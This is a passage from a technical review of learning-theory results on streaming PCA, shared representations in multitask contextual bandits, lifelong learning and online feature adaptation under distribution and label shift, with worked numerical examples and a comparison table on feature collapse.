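The proof uses a stream that begins with many random vectors of +1s and −1s. An adversary then adds a few vectors that copy the first half of one earlier vector and are otherwise zero or random. The top direction of the whole stream then reveals part of that vector's second half. Because the adversary could have copied any earlier vector, the learner's memory must contain information about all of them.

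A stricter bound applies to summaries that separate machines compute on parts of the data and then combine. Such summaries need on the order of d²/R² bits even for a squared error of 0.1. This bound doesn't apply to Oja's algorithm because it processes the data as one sequence.

Kacham and Woodruff (2024), in *Approximating the Top Eigenvector in Random Order Streams*, reduce the required R to the order of (log d)² however the items are arranged, so it no longer depends on the length of the stream. If an adversary chooses the items but their order is random, log d is enough. They also construct a stream with R slightly below log d on which Price and Xun's algorithm fails at every fixed step size, even in random order. Their own method for random order works whenever R exceeds some constant, but it has to store every unusually long item, because one such item can determine the top direction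 and the learner sees it only once.

These results concern a single feature, so they don't cover loss of rank, which requires several. Price and Xun leave open whether their algorithm extends to several directions.

### Features shared across tasks

With several features, one can ask what a learner gains by learning them together. Suppose a recommender serves M users and treats each user as a task. In every round, it sees a set of articles for each user, with each article described by a vector x of d numbers. It picks one article per user and observes a noisy reward for that article only. This is a contextual bandit problem. Regret here is the expected reward of the best choices minus that of the learner's choices.

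Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Representation Learning in Linear Bandits*, assume that the expected reward for user i is

wᵢ·(Bᵀx)

where B is a d × k matrix common to all users and wᵢ holds k weights for user i. The vector Bᵀx is the representation. If k is much smaller than d, each user has few weights of their own to learn.

With T rounds and a finite set of articles, learning each task separately gives regret of order M√(dT), up to logarithmic factors. Learning B jointly gives

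M√(kT) + √(dkMT)

The first part would remain even if the learner already knew B, and the rest comes from having to learn B. Yang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors. The table shows the three quantities for d = 100, k = 5 and T = 10,000, without constants and logarithms.

| Tasks | Separate learning | Known B | Extra cost of learning B |
|---|---|---|---|
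| 5 | 5,000 | 1,118 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 22,361 | 22,361 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 223,607 | 70,711 |

Joint learning brings no benefit with five tasks, but with 1,000 it reduces regret by about 70%, because every task contributes data about the same B.

### Where the proofs need varied data

Yang and colleagues' algorithm divides time into epochs. After each epoch, it fits B and all the wᵢ to that epoch's rewards by least squares, and in the next epoch it picks the articles that look best under this fit. The proof first shows that the fitted rewards are accurate on the inputs already seen, a step that works for any fixed inputs.

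The proof extends that accuracy to new inputs by assuming that contexts are i.i.d. draws from a Gaussian distribution with substantial variance in every direction, so an error in B along any direction would have shown up in the past data.

When the set of actions is infinite, the learner can test any direction it likes, but the tasks themselves must be diverse. Yang and colleagues require the smallest eigenvalue of

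(1/M) Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ

to be at least of order 1/k. If k = 2 and every task has the weights (1, 0), this eigenvalue is zero. The rewards never depend on the second feature, so no amount of data can reveal it. Pacchiano, Tripuraneni and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Representation Training in Sequential Tasks with Shared Structure*, point out that the 2020 analysis also effectively requires actions that cover all directions.

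For infinite action sets, the 2020 algorithm improves on separate learning only with more than about dk² tasks, or 2,500 in the example. *Nearly Minimax Algorithms for Linear Bandits with Shared Representation* (Yang, Lei and colleagues, 2022) reduces the regret to order d√(kMT) + kM√T, which improves on separate learning once M is slightly larger than k. This result holds whether the learner plays the tasks at the same time or one after another.

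### An adversary who withholds a direction

An adversary who chooses the contexts can prevent the learner from identifying B. Suppose d = 2 and k = 1, and the expected reward in every task is 0.5(x₁ + x₂). For 10,000 rounds, the adversary offers only inputs with x₂ = 0. The feature x₁ + c·x₂ then fits the data perfectly for any number c, including the correct value, c = 1. More tasks do not help, since none contains information about c. When the input (0, 1) arrives, the correct feature predicts a reward of 0.5, but the feature x₁ − x₂ predicts −0.5.

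This ignorance need not cause much regret. While x₂ is zero, c makes no difference to the learner's choices. Once (0, 1) appears, a few rewards are enough to estimate c for all tasks, because the tasks share the feature. With linear features, an adversary can introduce a new direction at most d times. A learner can therefore have low regret without ever identifying B, provided it can still respond to directions it has not needed before. A network whose features no longer respond to x₂ may lack that ability.

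### Adversarial contexts since 2020

Yang and colleagues left open whether any algorithm can achieve regret of order M√(kT) + √(dkMT) when an adversary chooses the contexts. The two obstacles they named were that existing analyses of shared features required i.i.d. inputs even for ordinary supervised learning, and that nobody knew how to use the shared features to bound the uncertainty about an unseen input.

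*Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Linear Bandits and Linear RL* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives a partial answer. It allows an adversary to choose the action sets and does not require diverse tasks. Its algorithm keeps the set of all combinations of B and wᵢ that fit the past rewards well enough, rather than a single estimate of B. It then makes the choices that would be best under the most optimistic combination. If a direction is missing from the past data, the set stays wide along it, and the optimistic choices produce the missing data.

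Sharing features makes the set smaller. The difference between two matrices of rank k has rank at most 2k, so the permitted error across all tasks is of order Mk + kd instead of Md. With d = 100, k = 5 and M = 100, this is 1,000 instead of 10,000. The resulting regret is of order

M√(dkT) + d√(kMT)

compared with Md√T for separate learning. Both parts are √d times larger than in the rate that Yang and colleagues asked for, which is a factor of ten in the example. The result also covers infinite action sets, where a lower bound in the same paper rules out the smaller rate. For finite sets, that lower bound does not settle the question.

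Hu and colleagues also consider rewards that no set of k shared features can fit exactly. If the best fit is wrong by up to ζ, regret grows by a term of order MT√d·ζ, which is proportional to the number of rounds. They show that the method needs relatively little data, but they knew of no efficient way to compute its choices.

Lu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Decision Process*, extend the theory to nonlinear features, with contexts that may be random or adversarial. Their bound is of order

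√( MT · D · (Mk + log N) )

where N measures the size of the class of feature maps and D is the eluder dimension of the resulting predictors. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which each one can still be a surprise, because two predictors that nearly agree on all the earlier inputs can disagree on it. For linear predictors, D is about d, and the bound reduces to that of Hu and colleagues, up to logarithmic factors.

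D can be enormous for ReLU features. The unit max(0, 2w·x − 1), with w and x of length 1, outputs 1 at x = w and 0 on every input at least 60 degrees away. If an adversary presents inputs that are all at least 60 degrees apart, each new input could be the first to activate some unit of this form. In 24 dimensions, there can be 196,560 such inputs. The regret bound still holds, but it is too large to be informative unless the stream is extremely long.

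Other work has relaxed different conditions. *Multi-task Representation Learning with Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2022) does not require knowing k and allows actions that do not vary in every direction, but its rewards and contexts are still stochastic. *Fast and Sample Efficient Multi-Task Representation Learning in Stochastic Contextual Bandits* (2024) assumes i.i.d. Gaussian contexts. It describes this assumption as restrictive once the learner starts choosing actions by their estimated reward, and suggests fixing B after the first epoch. A limited search found no algorithm that achieves the rate Yang and colleagues asked for under adversarial contexts, and no proof that achieving it is impossible for finite action sets.

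### When the shared features change

The B that tasks need may also change during a stream. *Representation Learning for Context-Dependent Decision-Making* (Qin, Menara and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks that arrive one after another, with shared features that change at times unknown to the learner. Its method alternates between exploring all d directions to estimate B and exploring only the r directions of the current estimate.

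Let ε measure how far the estimated directions lie outside the correct subspace. It is 0 for a perfect estimate and 1 if one estimated direction lies entirely outside. Over N rounds of a task, regret is then of order

r√N + Nε²

For d = 100, r = 5 and a million rounds, the regret from starting from scratch is about 100,000, again ignoring constants. It falls to 5,000 with a perfect estimate and 15,000 with an estimate with ε = 0.1. With ε = 1, it is about a million, so relying on features that miss one needed direction gives ten times the regret of starting from scratch. The learner can avoid this only by exploring outside its current features. The theorem assumes that every action of length up to 1 is always available, so the learner can explore freely.

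### Lifelong learning without a distribution over tasks

Alquier, Mai and Pontil (2016), in *Regret Bounds for Lifelong Learning*, make no assumption about how the tasks arise or in what order they come. Their learner chooses from a class of representations g and trains a prediction function h on top of g within each task. They bound the compound regret, which is the learner's average loss minus

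min over g of { (1/M) Σᵢ min over h of (average loss of h(g(x)) on task i) }

The competitor thus uses the best single representation for all M tasks, with the best prediction function for each task.

The algorithm starts with a probability for every g. Before each task it draws one at random, and afterwards it multiplies the probability of each g by exp(−ηL), where L is the average loss that g would have had on the task, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With K representations and losses between 0 and 1, the expected compound regret is at most

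β + √( ln K/(2M) )

where β bounds the regret of the learning method used within each task. For 1,000 representations and 1,000 tasks, the square root is about 0.06. If the method within tasks is online gradient descent with weights and gradients no longer than 1, β is √(2/n) for n examples per task, or 0.1 for 200 examples.

Instead of a distribution over tasks, the theorem requires bounded losses, starting probabilities and a regret bound within each task. As written, the update also needs the loss of every g, so the learner has to train a prediction function on each of the K representations in every task. This is feasible for 1,000 candidates, but a network with a million weights, each limited to two values, has 2^1,000,000 possible settings. About 35 million tasks would still bring the square root down to 0.1 for this network, because the number of tasks needed grows only with ln K. But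 the computation grows with K, so running the update is impossible.

The algorithm never deletes a representation, but it can take a long time to switch back to one after its probability falls. In the example with 1,000 tasks, the recommended η is about 0.24. If one representation has a loss 0.1 higher than another for 500 tasks, its probability relative to the other falls to about eight millionths of what it was. Its loss must then be 0.1 lower than the other's for another 500 tasks to restore the original ratio, whereas a dead ReLU unit may never recover.

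### Aligning and updating a network's features

Two methods from 2024 adapt a trained network's features to unlabelled data and have regret guarantees. Zhang and colleagues' Ada-ReAlign stores a summary of the source data's features and adapts the network so that the features of the incoming data match that summary.

It is difficult to choose how much recent data to use. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 and its mean drifts by 0.001 per step. An average over the last w items has a squared error of about 1/w from noise and (0.001w/2)² from lag. The total is about 0.10 for ten items, 0.013 for 100 and 0.25 for 1,000. If the drift were 100 times faster, the best window would contain only about six items. Ada-ReAlign therefore runs several base learners on windows of different lengths, and a combining learner gives more weight to those that have recently done well. If each window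 is twice as long as the last, 14 learners cover lengths from 1 to 8,192.

The distribution can keep changing at an unknown rate. The guarantee concerns the loss from imperfect alignment and assumes that this loss is convex, which it generally isn't as a function of a deep network's weights. As with Gaussian targets, good alignment doesn't prove that the features are good, because the features of individual inputs can change while their overall distribution stays the same.

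Alignment can also do harm under label shift, where the class frequencies change but each class looks the same as before. Suppose a feature is −1 for class A and +1 for class B. If class B rises from 50% to 90% of the stream, the feature's average should rise from 0 to 0.8, and forcing it back to 0 would distort a feature that was correct.

A classifier can correct for label shift by reweighting its probabilities. If it was trained on balanced classes and gives class A a probability of 0.4, but A now makes up 90% of the stream, the corrected probability is

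0.4 × 0.9/(0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.86

The learner can estimate the new class frequencies without labels. If it is known to predict A for 80% of A inputs and 20% of B inputs, and now predicts A for 74% of all inputs, the share of A is (0.74 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.9. Collapsed features would make this impossible, because the classifier would predict A equally often for both classes and the denominator would be zero.

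Earlier methods for online label shift adjusted only the final layer or its outputs. Ruihan Wu and colleagues' OLS-OFU also updates the features by self-supervised learning on the incoming data, then refits the final layer on stored labelled data. Its regret guarantees resemble those of the earlier methods, but the competitor uses the same sequence of updated features as the learner. The guarantee therefore becomes more valuable when the updates improve the features, since the competitor improves too. But regret can stay low even if the features collapse, because the collapse also makes the competitor worse.

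### The results compared

| Result | Stream | Features | Quantity bounded | Does it exclude collapse in a deep network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Streaming PCA* | i.i.d. | one linear direction | error of the estimated direction | No, it covers one linear feature |
| Price and Xun | any order, with a large spectral ratio | one linear direction | angle to the top direction | No, it covers one linear feature |
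| Yang and colleagues | i.i.d. Gaussian contexts, for finite action sets | k shared linear features | regret over all tasks | No, features are linear and contexts must vary |
| Hu and colleagues | adversarial action sets | k shared linear features | regret over all tasks | No, features are linear |
| Lu and colleagues | random or adversarial contexts | a general nonlinear class | regret over all tasks | No, the bound can be very weak for ReLU features |
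| Qin and colleagues | successive tasks, with shared features that change | r shared linear features | regret, given the error in the estimated features | No, features are linear |
| Alquier and colleagues | any sequence of tasks | a class of candidate representations | compound regret | No, it searches all candidates instead of training one network |
| Ada-ReAlign | unlabelled inputs with a changing distribution | adapted network features | excess alignment loss | No, it assumes a convex loss |
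| OLS-OFU | unlabelled inputs with changing class frequencies | network features updated by self-supervision | regret on the updated features | No, the competitor uses the same features |
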